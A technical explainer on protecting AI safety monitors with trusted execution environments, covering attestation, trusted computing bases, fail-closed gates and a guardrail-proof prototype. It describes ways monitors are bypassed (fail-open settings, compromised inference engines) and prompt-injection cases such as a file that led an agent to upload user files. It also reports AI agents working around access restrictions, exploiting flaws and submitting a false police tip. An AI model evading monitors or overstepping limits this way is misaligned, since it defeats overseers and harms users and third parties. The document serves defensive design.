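# Isolating safety monitors in deployed AI systems with trusted execution environments

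## What does a trusted execution environment protect in an AI service?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a computer whose code and memory the hardware protects from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. Cloud customers in finance and health care use TEEs to process confidential data on rented servers. The organisation that operates an AI service can use the same hardware to protect its safety monitor, which checks prompts, outputs or actions, decides whether they may proceed, and records the decision. The monitor commonly runs with the same rights as the software around it, so an intruder who takes over that software can switch off the checks or rewrite the logs. Users, auditors and regulators also have to trust the operator's claim that the checks ran. If the monitor runs inside a TEE, taking over the surrounding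 software no longer gives an intruder control of the monitor, and the hardware can issue signed evidence of which program started in the TEE.

### One request through the serving stack

The serving stack is all the software and hardware between a user's request and the model's response. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. A program called the agent harness puts the instruction and the conversation so far into an HTTP request and sends it to the service (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*). Many services receive requests through a gateway, a server that authenticates the customer, enforces quotas and picks a model or an outside provider. The user's encrypted connection usually ends at the gateway. Whoever runs the gateway can therefore read prompts, tool calls and responses, and also writes the logs later used to account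 for them (Wang and Tian, 2026, *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*).

Behind the gateway, a scheduler picks a machine by weighing how busy each one is against whether it already holds the KV cache, the intermediate results the model computed for earlier parts of the conversation. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes a production version at Alibaba. A Frontend sends the prompt's length and cache keys to a Master, receives the addresses of suitable workers, and submits the tokenized text to those workers directly. On the worker, an inference engine such as the open-source vLLM queues the request, batches it with other users' requests and runs the batch on the GPU. The output tokens go back to the harness. If the output calls for a tool, such as a command that runs the test, the harness acts as tool runner, executes the command and sends a new request with the result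 appended. According to Lee and colleagues, such loops can take anywhere from a few model calls to hundreds.

*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that the software on the CPU schedules, batches and issues commands without needing to inspect the text, while the GPU processes the text and holds most of the private data. A safety monitor needs to read the text, so it has to run where the text is available in plaintext.

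### Where the checks and the logs sit

A monitor consists of a safety classifier, which is a model or rule set that scores a text or an action as acceptable or not, and a gate, which is the code that enforces the verdict by letting a message through or stopping it. In LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, the operator sets up both in the gateway's configuration file. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* page lists when a check can run: before the model call, in parallel with it, after it, or on a background logging worker once the call has finished. A check on the logging worker can record a verdict but can't block anything. An operator can also write a check as a Python class and name it in the same file for the gateway to load, as LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* page shows. Some checks call a classifier on another company's servers, but the gate that acts on the reply still runs in the gateway.

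The same file determines how much the checks cover. Settings can exempt streamed replies, system messages or the results of tool calls, at least for many of the available checks. An operator might exempt system messages because some desktop applications send a long system prompt with every request, and a strict filter may block that prompt even when the user's own words are harmless. In the integration described in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, a setting named "fail_open" is on by default, so a message passes if the check fails to run properly. Anyone who can edit the file can also use these settings to get harmful messages past the checks.

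Safety checks can also run on the serving model's internal activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents Anthropic's production design, which starts with a small classifier of this kind, called a probe. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, a separate model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the probe depends on the inference engine, this kind of monitor is harder to move into its own compartment than a text filter at the gateway.

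Attackers have reached these places. In March 2026, a credential stealer got into two LiteLLM releases on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. In one release, the malicious code was in the proxy server's own source file (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). PyPI quarantined the package within hours. The code targeted credentials and left the safety checks alone, but it could have altered them because it ran inside the gateway process.

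Shi and colleagues attacked the inference engine vLLM. They used a known flaw that let outsiders run code in older versions, and replaced the function that looks up each request's KV cache with one that always returned the first request's cache. Two test users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves to the model at the same time, and both received a greeting addressed to Alice. The GPU had executed only its normal routines, so conventional security tools had nothing unusual to detect. The researchers also counted 146,000 lines of code and 31 catalogued vulnerabilities in vLLM, and 2.4 million lines and 18 vulnerabilities in PyTorch, the machine-learning library that many such systems use.

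### The reference monitor and privilege separation

The trusted computing base (TCB) for a security claim is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold. For the claim that every prompt passed through a certain classifier, the TCB in an ordinary deployment includes the gateway and all its libraries, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines on a server), and every administrator with access to any of them. An outsider has to trust all of these to accept the claim.

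The standard for a smaller base dates from 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and hired James Anderson's company to study the problem. A panel of experts, chaired by E. L. Glaser and with Anderson among its members, examined how to stop a malicious user from reading what he should not. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. The panel set three conditions:

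- **Tamperproof.** An attacker who can change the mechanism can change its verdicts.
- **Always invoked.** If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same conditions themselves. Complete mediation is the usual name for the property that nothing can bypass the check.
- **Small enough to verify.** Someone must be able to analyse and test the mechanism completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

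Anderson's example of failure was a commercial computer, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory. For input and output, however, the program called on GCOS III, most of which ran with that restriction suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the reference monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

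A guardrail inside a gateway is not much better at meeting these conditions. Code in the same process can tamper with it, a line of configuration can exempt whole classes of messages from its checks, and the code that shares its privileges is too large to test exhaustively.

Privilege separation, the established remedy within a single machine, divides a program so that the part exposed to attackers has few rights and a small protected part holds the rest. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applied it to OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. The OpenSSH server needs the highest system rights, for example to use the machine's private key, but it must also read data from strangers on the internet. In the original design, one process did both, so a single programming error could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

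In the new design, each connection gets two processes, a child and a monitor. The child handles all the network traffic. It has no special rights, runs under its own user identity and has an empty directory as its file system. It sends requests for privileged operations to the monitor, which keeps a table of the requests that are valid at each stage of the login. At the start, the child may request a set of key-exchange parameters and one signature. After the key exchange, it may only check whether a user name is valid, and after that it may submit login attempts. The monitor shuts down if it receives anything else. The private key stays in the monitor, which signs hashes that the child submits, so an attacker who controls the child cannot copy the key.

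Counting libraries, 67.7% of the lines of code now ran without privilege. The change modified about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000, and a typical login took 0.777 seconds, up from 0.775. Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future programming errors would no longer yield extra rights. They call this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Actual bugs provide stronger evidence. The split would have contained several that had earlier given attackers full control, including one in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found. It would also have contained some that were discovered only after the design was in place. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies the same split to AI agents, with the model's reasoning in the unprivileged process and the execution of actions in the privileged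 one.

OpenSSH relies on the operating system to keep the two processes apart. An intruder who controls the kernel can cross that boundary, and so can the operator's own administrators.

### What the hardware adds

A TEE puts the boundary below the operating system. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's server processors do this for a virtual machine. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates an encryption key for each protected virtual machine, and the memory controller uses that key to encrypt everything that leaves the chip. The host, which includes the underlying machine's operating system, hypervisor and administrators, never holds the key. Encryption alone wouldn't stop a malicious hypervisor from restoring an old copy of a memory page or swapping one page for another. The processor therefore keeps a table of which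 page belongs where, checks it on memory accesses and raises a fault if there is a mismatch.

The host still has considerable power over the protected machine. It schedules the machine, supplies its memory and carries its network and disk traffic, so any data that leaves the TEE needs its own encryption. The host can also stop the machine at any moment. An administrator of the host therefore cannot secretly rewrite a safety monitor's gate to approve everything, but can shut the monitor down. Whether traffic then stops or bypasses the monitor depends on how the operator has configured the service. Of Anderson's conditions, the hardware provides tamper resistance against the host. The designer must still ensure complete mediation and keep the monitor small, and attackers can exploit a bug in the protected program through ordinary input just as they could outside a TEE.

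### An attestation, step by step

Isolation alone does nothing for outsiders, because an operator could claim to use a TEE and run the monitor unprotected, or run a different program altogether. Remote attestation addresses this. It is a statement signed by the hardware that tells a distant party which measurement is running, the measurement being a cryptographic hash of the code and initial state loaded into the TEE. The distant party is the verifier, who may be a user, an auditor or a regulator. On AMD's hardware the exchange goes as follows:

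1. **Hashing at load time.** The Secure Processor takes in the initial memory page by page. For each page it computes *new digest = SHA-384(current digest, hash of the page, address, page type, access permissions)*. Since every step folds in the previous digest, one changed byte, a different address or a different loading order alters the final value, which becomes the measurement.
2. **The challenge.** The verifier sends a nonce, a random value that it has never used before.
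3. **Binding the key.** The software inside the TEE generates a key pair for an encrypted connection. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and places the result in a 64-byte field of the report that is reserved for its own data.
4. **Signing.** The Secure Processor signs the report, which holds this field, the measurement and the versions of the chip's firmware. The signing key derives from secrets fused into the chip at manufacture and from the firmware version, so the same chip signs with a different key after an update.
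5. **Checking the signature.** The verifier follows the chain of certificates from the chip's key up to AMD's root key, of which it should hold its own copy, and makes sure that AMD has not revoked any of them.
6. **Checking the contents.** The verifier compares the measurement with the value it expects and the 64-byte field with its nonce and the key it was offered. It also confirms that debugging is off and the firmware is recent enough. Only then does it send anything confidential over the connection.

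The nonce prevents the host from reusing an old report, and the key prevents a relay, in which the host shows a genuine TEE report and then connects the user to some other program. Wang and Tian's gateway binds together the client's challenge, the measurement, a key for the encrypted channel and a second key that the protected code later uses to sign a record of each request. Their client keeps its own list of acceptable measurements, so the operator can publish new versions of the protected code but cannot make the client accept them.

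Attestation depends on an expected value that somebody has to compute. Asad and colleagues note that this takes a build process that produces the same result to the last byte, since even a timestamp inside a program file changes the hash. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system in memory and the start-up options, but not what the machine later loads from a disk or the network. Classifier weights read from disk after start-up are therefore not covered, unless the measured code checks their hash before using them. Attestation also works as well for a backdoored image as for a sound one, because a correct measurement only identifies the program.

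### Kinds of TEE and whom the verifier trusts

Available products draw the protected region at different places, and with the region the list of trusted parties changes.

| Kind | What lies inside | Whom the verifier trusts | Whom the hardware or hypervisor keeps out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process enclave (Intel SGX) | Part of one program | Intel; the authors of the enclave's code | The rest of the program, the operating system, the hypervisor |
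| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small machine split off from a customer's virtual machine | Amazon, including its hypervisor; the authors of the enclave's image | The customer's virtual machine and its administrators |
| Confidential VM (AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, Arm CCA) | A whole virtual machine with its operating system | The chip's maker; everyone whose software runs in the machine | The host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators |
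| GPU in confidential mode (NVIDIA) | GPU memory and its links, joined to a confidential VM | NVIDIA, and everyone whom the confidential VM requires | The same host |

An enclave is a small TEE that holds one program or one minimal system image. Intel's SGX has the least trusted code, which suits a gate or a log writer. However, developers must redesign their programs around it, and *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) names that burden as a main reason why cloud customers never widely adopted it. *OTRO* (2026) notes that the overhead of moving memory pages in and out also limits an SGX enclave's practical size, whereas a confidential VM can use terabytes of memory.

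Nitro Enclaves, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, moves some processor cores and memory from a customer's virtual machine to a second one that has no disk, network card or login and can be reached only through a local channel. Wang and Tian built a prototype of their gateway on it and completed 30 live streaming requests with attested keys. An AI operator that rents from Amazon can use Nitro Enclaves to isolate a monitor from the operator's own staff, but not from Amazon, because Amazon's hypervisor enforces the isolation.

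A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, and runs existing applications unchanged. AMD's version relies on its Secure Processor, while Intel's TDX relies on the TDX module, Intel software that runs in a special processor mode and handles every transition between the host and the protected machine. Misono and colleagues put Arm's CCA in the same class, though only the AMD and Intel versions were publicly available in 2024. The drawback is a larger TCB, which includes a full operating system and typically millions of lines of code. The TEE also protects the virtual machine as a single unit, so if the gateway and the monitor share one confidential VM, an intruder who becomes its administrator controls both.

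All of these products require the verifier to trust whoever houses the machine, since someone with physical possession and the right equipment can defeat the protection. Asad and colleagues observe that in today's clouds the company that houses the hardware usually runs the hypervisor too, so customers trust it to house the hardware but distrust it as the hypervisor's operator. Users and regulators are in the same position with an AI company that has its own data centres.

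A classifier that is itself a large model needs a GPU, and a confidential VM alone does not protect data there. NVIDIA's confidential mode adds that protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a configuration in which the hardware encrypts the link between processor and GPU and the links among several GPUs. The verifier receives an Intel report on the VM and an NVIDIA report on the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain has passed verification. Shi and colleagues used this hardware but put much less than a whole serving stack inside the TEE. Their monitor, 5,600 lines of Rust, runs inside with sole control of the GPU, while vLLM stays outside and handles only encrypted text. The monitor keeps users' data separate and does not judge content, but its design keeps vLLM's 146,000 lines of code out of the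 TCB.

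## Which parts of the service must be trusted, and against whom?

Shi and colleagues could leave vLLM outside the trusted computing base because they claimed only to keep each user's data separate from other users'. A claim about safety checks needs its own analysis, and the result depends on the attacker. A boundary that holds against someone who has broken into the inference engine may give no protection against the company that runs the service.

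### The adversaries

Outside attackers can exploit a bug to take over the inference engine, as in the vLLM experiment, and gain all the privileges of its process. If the monitor runs in the same process, they can skip the call to the classifier, change a response after the check, or forge an approval in the log. They may also look for a flaw in the operating system's kernel that would give them administrator access to the whole machine. They start with no control over the hypervisor or the hardware.

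An AI agent can get around its controls even when nobody has broken into the system. One cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent reads. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that training can't rule this out. The model receives its operator's instructions and the attacker's document as one sequence of tokens, and an attacker can imitate even the tokens that mark a passage as a system instruction. Any learned rule for telling the two apart therefore has some input that defeats it, and so does a safety classifier that reads the same text. This argument doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one test, in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that, among ordinary set-up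 steps, asked Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the legitimate user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect.

Agents also break rules when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around access restrictions, with minimal real-world impact. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic classed most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent could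 work around a safety monitor in the same way if the monitor is within its reach.

A host administrator or an employee of the cloud provider controls the machine the service runs on. That person, or a thief who has the administrator's password, can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory, replace its disk image or restore an old snapshot. The software inside the virtual machine may show no sign of this.

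Finally, the operator may skip the checks it advertises, because classifiers cost money, add delay and sometimes block harmless requests from paying customers. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) design for a malicious operator of an AI gateway who can run any code on the host, change its databases and observe all its network traffic. Unlike a host administrator who attacks a monitor that the operator wants to run, a dishonest operator may never start one. Isolation can't prevent that, but attestation lets a client notice. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), for example, every answer comes with a fresh attestation of the open-source program that applied the guardrail.

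Isolating the monitor does not stop a user from wording a harmful request so that the classifier approves it. The monitor would run as designed and still misclassify the request.

### What a process, a container, a virtual machine and a TEE each stop

The easiest way for the operator to move the monitor out of the inference engine is to run it as a separate process with its own user identity, as in OpenSSH. This protects the monitor until an intruder finds a flaw in the kernel or obtains administrator rights.

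A container gives a program its own restricted view of files, network and other processes. Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can defeat their isolation. The container software gVisor reduces this exposure by handling most of a program's system calls itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs in its chat service.

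A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an intruder who controls that kernel must still break the hypervisor to get out. The first version of Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine with six isolation mechanisms. Only the two that operated outside that machine's kernel would still work if the agent gained administrator access to the virtual machine.

All of these boundaries leave the host in control. A TEE removes the host's access to the monitor's memory, and so gives a safety monitor the protection it needs from its surroundings. An agent that runs untrusted commands needs a sandbox instead, which limits what the program inside can do to its surroundings.

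The table shows whether each placement of the monitor holds against each adversary.

| Where the monitor runs | Intruder in the engine's process | Intruder with administrator rights in the engine's operating system | Administrator of the host or cloud | Operator who deploys no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same process as the engine | Fails | Fails | Fails | Client cannot tell |
| Own process or container | Holds | Fails | Fails | Client cannot tell |
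| Own virtual machine | Holds | Holds | Fails | Client cannot tell |
| Same confidential VM as the engine, in its own process | Holds | Fails | Holds, but the host can halt the monitor | Client can tell from the attestation |
| Own TEE | Holds | Holds | Holds, but the host can halt the monitor | Client can tell from the attestation |

Putting the whole serving stack into one confidential VM protects it from the cloud provider running the host but does little against an outside attacker, because the VM does not separate the programs inside it. An intruder who exploits a bug in the engine to become administrator of the VM can rewrite the monitor in memory. Remote attestation would not reveal this, because it measures what the VM loaded at startup, so users would keep receiving valid reports for a monitor that no longer checks anything.

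Isolation also makes it harder for defenders to detect problems. Corporate customers asked Anthropic why their intrusion-detection software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The boundary that contained Claude also kept that software out, and Anthropic's remedy, exporting event logs after the fact, falls short of live monitoring. An operator that shuts its own staff out of a safety monitor will find it equally hard to notice when something inside has gone wrong.

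### One claim, component by component

The TCB for the claim "no response reaches the user unless this classifier version scored it and a record was written" contains every component that could make the claim false if an attacker fully controlled it. A designer finds the TCB by checking each component in turn. In an ordinary deployment, almost every component belongs to it. A compromised engine could send unchecked text straight to the gateway, a compromised gateway could replace an approved response, and a compromised host could alter either program.

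Cryptography can shorten the list. The gate and the classifier move into a TEE of their own, and the client accepts only responses sealed with a key that the gate alone holds. Sealing here means encrypting a message and adding a cryptographic tag that nobody can compute without the key. One request then runs as follows:

1. When the gate starts, it generates its key inside the TEE. It also hashes the classifier's weights and compares the result with a value in its own measured code.
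2. The client checks the attestation, including the link between the measurement and the gate's key. It then sends its request, encrypted for the gate, with a fresh nonce.
3. The gate decrypts the request, keeps a copy and passes the text to the inference engine.
4. The engine returns a candidate response, and the gate has the classifier score it together with the stored request.
5. If the classifier approves, the gate writes a record of the request, the response, the classifier version and the verdict, and waits for the log to confirm it.
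6. The gate seals the response together with the nonce and sends it. The client discards anything without a valid seal.

Going through the components again gives a different result:

| Component | The worst an attacker in control of it could do | Trusted for this claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway and scheduler | Delay, drop or misdirect messages | No |
| Inference engine, main model and their GPUs | Produce any text at all, which the gate then scores | No |
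| Host and its administrators | Halt the gate or cut its connections | No |
| Gate and the software it runs on | Seal a response that nobody scored | Yes |
| Classifier, its weights and the hardware that runs it | Return a verdict without scoring the text | Yes |
| Log storage | Confirm a record and then discard it | Only if the record has to survive |
| Processor, its firmware and its maker | Reveal the gate's key or sign a false attestation | Yes |
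| Client software | Accept text without a seal, or a gate with the wrong measurement | Yes |
| Whoever supplies the expected measurement | Endorse a gate that approves everything | Yes |

The engine and the main model don't have to be trusted, because the gate scores the exact bytes that it seals. An intruder in vLLM can make the model's output harmful, but can't get the client to accept it without a score and a record. This works only if a compromised engine can't falsify the classifier's other inputs. The gate has to take the prompt from the client, since the engine could substitute a harmless one. If the classifier reads the model's internal activations, as the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* does, the engine must be trusted too, because it supplies those activations and could falsify them.

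The engine is outside the TCB for this claim, but that doesn't make it trustworthy in general. It still handles every prompt in plaintext and could leak any of them. If it had mixed up Alice's and Bob's answers, as in the vLLM attack, the gate would have scored and recorded both, so the claim would have held even though the service had failed its users.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes a working prototype with a comparable division, an enclave gateway between users and outside model providers. In Xie and colleagues' design, the enclave terminates the client's encrypted session, relays requests and responses unchanged, and holds the list of permitted destinations. The host handles authentication, scheduling, billing and management. None of the eighteen fields in the channel between enclave and host can carry message text or a network address. The relay is 851 lines long but contains no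 classifier, so a gate that judges content would have a larger TCB that includes the classifier and the software that runs it.

Xie and colleagues also explain why designers can't shrink the enclave by leaving the message path on the host. If the enclave holds only a side component, the host still reads every message and can rewrite it, even if the side component's attestation is sound. A monitor that only receives copies of the traffic can therefore score every copy correctly while the user receives different messages.

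### Guarding the use of the key

An attacker who stole the sealing key could impersonate the gate, but doesn't need the key if the gate will seal whatever it receives. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) studied this problem in agents that sign transactions or documents with a key held in hardware. The hardware stopped anyone from copying the key, but an agent misled by injected instructions could still request a signature on the wrong thing. This is a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate rights. In the unprotected baseline, attacks succeeded in 14.6% to 22.9% of runs, depending on the model. Preventing them required further checks on the session, the permitted scope and the meaning of each request.

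*Governable AI* (2025), which proposes cryptographic protection for the rules an AI system must obey, describes chips that receive a hash, sign it internally and return the signature. Such a chip can't verify that a classifier scored the text that was hashed. The gate must therefore compute the hash itself, from the bytes it has just scored, and provide no other way to obtain a seal.

*Governable AI* also analyzes its design one component at a time. It argues that tampering with the module that enforces the rules would require defeating the trusted hardware underneath, because changing even one byte alters the module's hash and the hardware refuses to run it. This argument doesn't cover an intruder who exploits a bug in the unmodified module while it runs, so the module's code stays in the trusted computing base (TCB) however well the hardware works.

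The seal must also tie a response to its request. Otherwise the host could store an approved answer and deliver it later in reply to another question. The nonce prevents this. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* gets a similar result by including a hash of the input and the response together in each attestation.

When a response is streamed, a seal added at the end comes too late for a coding agent that has already acted on the first tool call. The relay built by Xie and colleagues protects each piece of a response as it passes. It forwards the end marker only after the provider has finished, so the client can tell if someone cut the response short. A gate that also checks content delays the text, because it has to hold each piece until the classifier has scored it. If the classifier only scores complete responses, the gate can't stream at all without breaking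 the claim that text is checked before release.

A company that can't use TEEs can still make an attacker's work harder. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate verification server with simple code that the company can closely monitor for changes. An attacker then has to take over both the verification server and the inference server. Separate teams could each run a server in isolation from the others. This protects against outsiders and single insiders, but remote users still have to trust the company that the servers exist.

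### The other ways out

The seal protects a user who wants the checks, but one who wants unfiltered text can write a client that accepts unsealed messages, and then needs only an accomplice inside the engine to send them. The service can stop the two of them only if the engine has no route to the outside except through the gate. Whoever controls the network has to enforce this, so the network configuration is back in the TCB.

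Agents have many more such routes. If an agent deletes a database through a tool call, the harm is done before any response reaches the user, so a gate on responses can't prevent it. The tool runner therefore needs its own gate. For instance, it could execute only commands that carry the monitor's seal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check at this point in the company's test environments. When a classifier flags an attempt to escape, the check blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

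Network access needs a gate too, and a list of approved addresses may not be enough. Cowork's virtual machine could reach only approved domains, including Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could give Claude hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude then uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the filter allowed it because the address was on the list. Anthropic added a proxy that passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. The company notes that gVisor and the hypervisors had held up well, while it had written the filter that failed itself. A safety monitor's gate will usually be custom code as well.

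Designers can also be wrong about which routes exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test set-up described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Because nobody believed this connection existed, it had no gate. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, as is standard in such tests.

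Xie and colleagues point out that an enclave could also leak text to its host in less obvious ways, through error messages, usage statistics, request headers and the addresses that a program looks up. They concede that their design leaves the size and timing of encrypted messages visible, which lets an observer partly reconstruct a streamed response.

Even complete mediation of all these routes does not guarantee overall safety. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish overall safety from authorization security, meaning that the system never executes a forbidden action. A user with permission to send email can have an agent send a harmful message. A gate that enforces permissions will let the message through, so it will be stopped only if the classifier flags it as harmful.

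### Failing closed

The host can stop the monitor at any time, and TEE designs generally don't try to prevent this. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), which uses Arm's TEE for small devices, follows the standard threat model for that hardware and leaves denial of service out of scope. Because no TEE can guarantee that a safety monitor keeps running, the designer has to decide what the service does when the monitor stops.

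A service fails open if messages pass unchecked while the monitor is down, as they do under the default setting of LiteLLM's Gray Swan integration. An attacker who controls the host can then bypass the monitor by stopping it, which is much easier than breaking its encryption. A service fails closed if nothing passes until the monitor returns. Sealed responses fail closed by design, because only the gate can seal a response and the client accepts nothing unsealed. Xie and colleagues state that the host of their gateway can make a request fail but can't make a client accept an altered response as a success. Their client also withholds the text of a request until the attestation is verified, and sends nothing if any check fails.

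Tool runners and network connections must follow the same rule, refusing by default and requiring a new approval for each action. The gate must treat a timeout, a classifier error or a full log as a refusal, because otherwise an attacker will deliberately cause one of them to get past it. The gate writes the record before it releases the response, so a host can't obtain an unrecorded response by halting the gate between the two steps. Such a halt only leaves a record of a response that was never released.

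Failing closed makes the service less reliable, since every fault in the monitor becomes an outage and anyone who can crash the monitor can shut the service down. Anthropic had a similar problem with Cowork. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any start-up failure made the product unusable. The company moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside, so the agent could still talk to the user and help find the fault. Similarly, the operator of a safety monitor can run several identical copies of it and let harmless functions, such as the status page, work without it. An emergency switch that sends traffic around the monitor would let the host bypass it by causing an emergency.

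Anthropic applied the same rule to its own testing after the incidents of 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, it has restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

An outside auditor is in a weaker position than a client because the auditor takes no part in the conversation and so cannot refuse a response. A dishonest operator could run a properly attested monitor for clients that check the attestation, while sending everyone else to an engine with no monitor. The auditor would find a valid attestation and an orderly log, but no record of the unmonitored traffic.

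## How does an enclave placed between user and model check the traffic?

Two prototypes from 2026 put an enclave between a user and a model. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Xisen Jin and colleagues at Sahara AI and the University of Southern California run a guardrail in the enclave and have the hardware sign evidence that it ran. Xie and colleagues built a gateway that does not judge content, defined its security precisely, and measured the delay the enclave itself adds.

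### From public wrapper to signed answer

Jin and colleagues consider a developer who advertises a guardrail but leaves it switched off. In a made-up example on their project page, the ALICE Finance Copilot is labeled as giving fact-checked answers, but its fact checker is off and a hidden system prompt instructs the agent to exaggerate the returns on ALICE stock. Because system prompts are trade secrets, the developer would not want to publish the whole agent for inspection. The proof therefore has to show that the guardrail is running while keeping the agent private.

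1. The developer bundles an open-source guardrail and its configuration into a public wrapper program, *f*.
2. The TEE loads *f* and records its measurement, *m*.
3. The developer passes the private agent to the running wrapper as a secret input. Because *m* is already fixed, it doesn't depend on the agent, and anyone can compute it from the public source.
4. A user sends an input, *x*. The wrapper runs the agent on it, applies the guardrail to the input, the tool calls and the output, and obtains a response, *r*.
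5. The wrapper computes *d = Hash(x, r)* and requests an attestation that contains both *m* and *d*.
6. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the value for the public source, and recomputes *d* from the question asked and the answer received.

The signature and *m* establish only that a genuine TEE was running *f*. They don't show that the guardrail passed the answer, because the hardware signs whatever value of *d* the program supplies. Somebody therefore has to read the source code of *f* and confirm that it commits only to text the guardrail has passed.

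A gate with its own sealing key needs one attestation per session, whereas this design produces one per answer. In return, a user can save an answer with its attestation and show both to an auditor, who can check them offline without having taken part in the conversation.

### The Telegram demonstration

Jin and colleagues built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs tools and answers messages on its owner's behalf, with GPT-5.1 as the model, and ran it on AWS Nitro Enclaves. The enclave image holds a minimal Linux kernel, Node.js, Python and a boot script that isolates the network, starts the network proxies, registers the guardrail and launches the agent. OpenClaw can send model calls only to a small server inside the enclave, which stands in for the model provider and applies the guardrail to every prompt, tool call and reply. The team turned off streaming to simplify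 the checks.

The agent is a bot on the messaging service Telegram. In one sample conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token and requests an attested answer. The bot advises against it and adds a summary of the attestation. A special command retrieves the full document.

The demonstration proves less than the design does because it commits only to a hash of the response. A dishonest developer could therefore reuse an approved answer as the reply to a different question. The document's timestamp would expose reuse of an old answer, but not of a recent one.

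The verification instructions on the project page also have a gap. They tell the user to compare a value named PCR2. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR2 covers only the applications in an enclave image, while PCR1 covers the kernel and boot files and PCR0 covers the whole image file. A developer who tampered with the kernel would change PCR0 and PCR1 but could leave PCR2 unchanged, so a careful verifier should also compare PCR0.

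Users also have to ask. An answer without an attestation carries no evidence either way, and Telegram will display it just the same.

### What the tests measured

The team simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code, and the measurement failed to match in 10 of 10 trials. They altered a random byte of the attestation, and the signature check failed in 100 of 100. They modified the response shown to the user, and the hash check failed in 100 of 100. These results confirm that the prototype performs its cryptographic checks correctly, as one would expect of any working hash and signature. No trial tested the more dangerous attack of getting a signature on text that the guardrail had never seen.

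The timing tests used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, scored conversations from ToxicChat, a dataset of real exchanges between users and a chatbot. Loki, an open-source fact checker, extracted the claims in each response to questions from the FacTool-KBQA dataset and searched the web for evidence.

| Task | With the enclave | Without | Added time |
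|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Response, ToxicChat | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Response, FacTool-KBQA | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |
| Generating an attestation | 98 ms | none | |
| Verifying it, on the user's side | 5 ms | none | |

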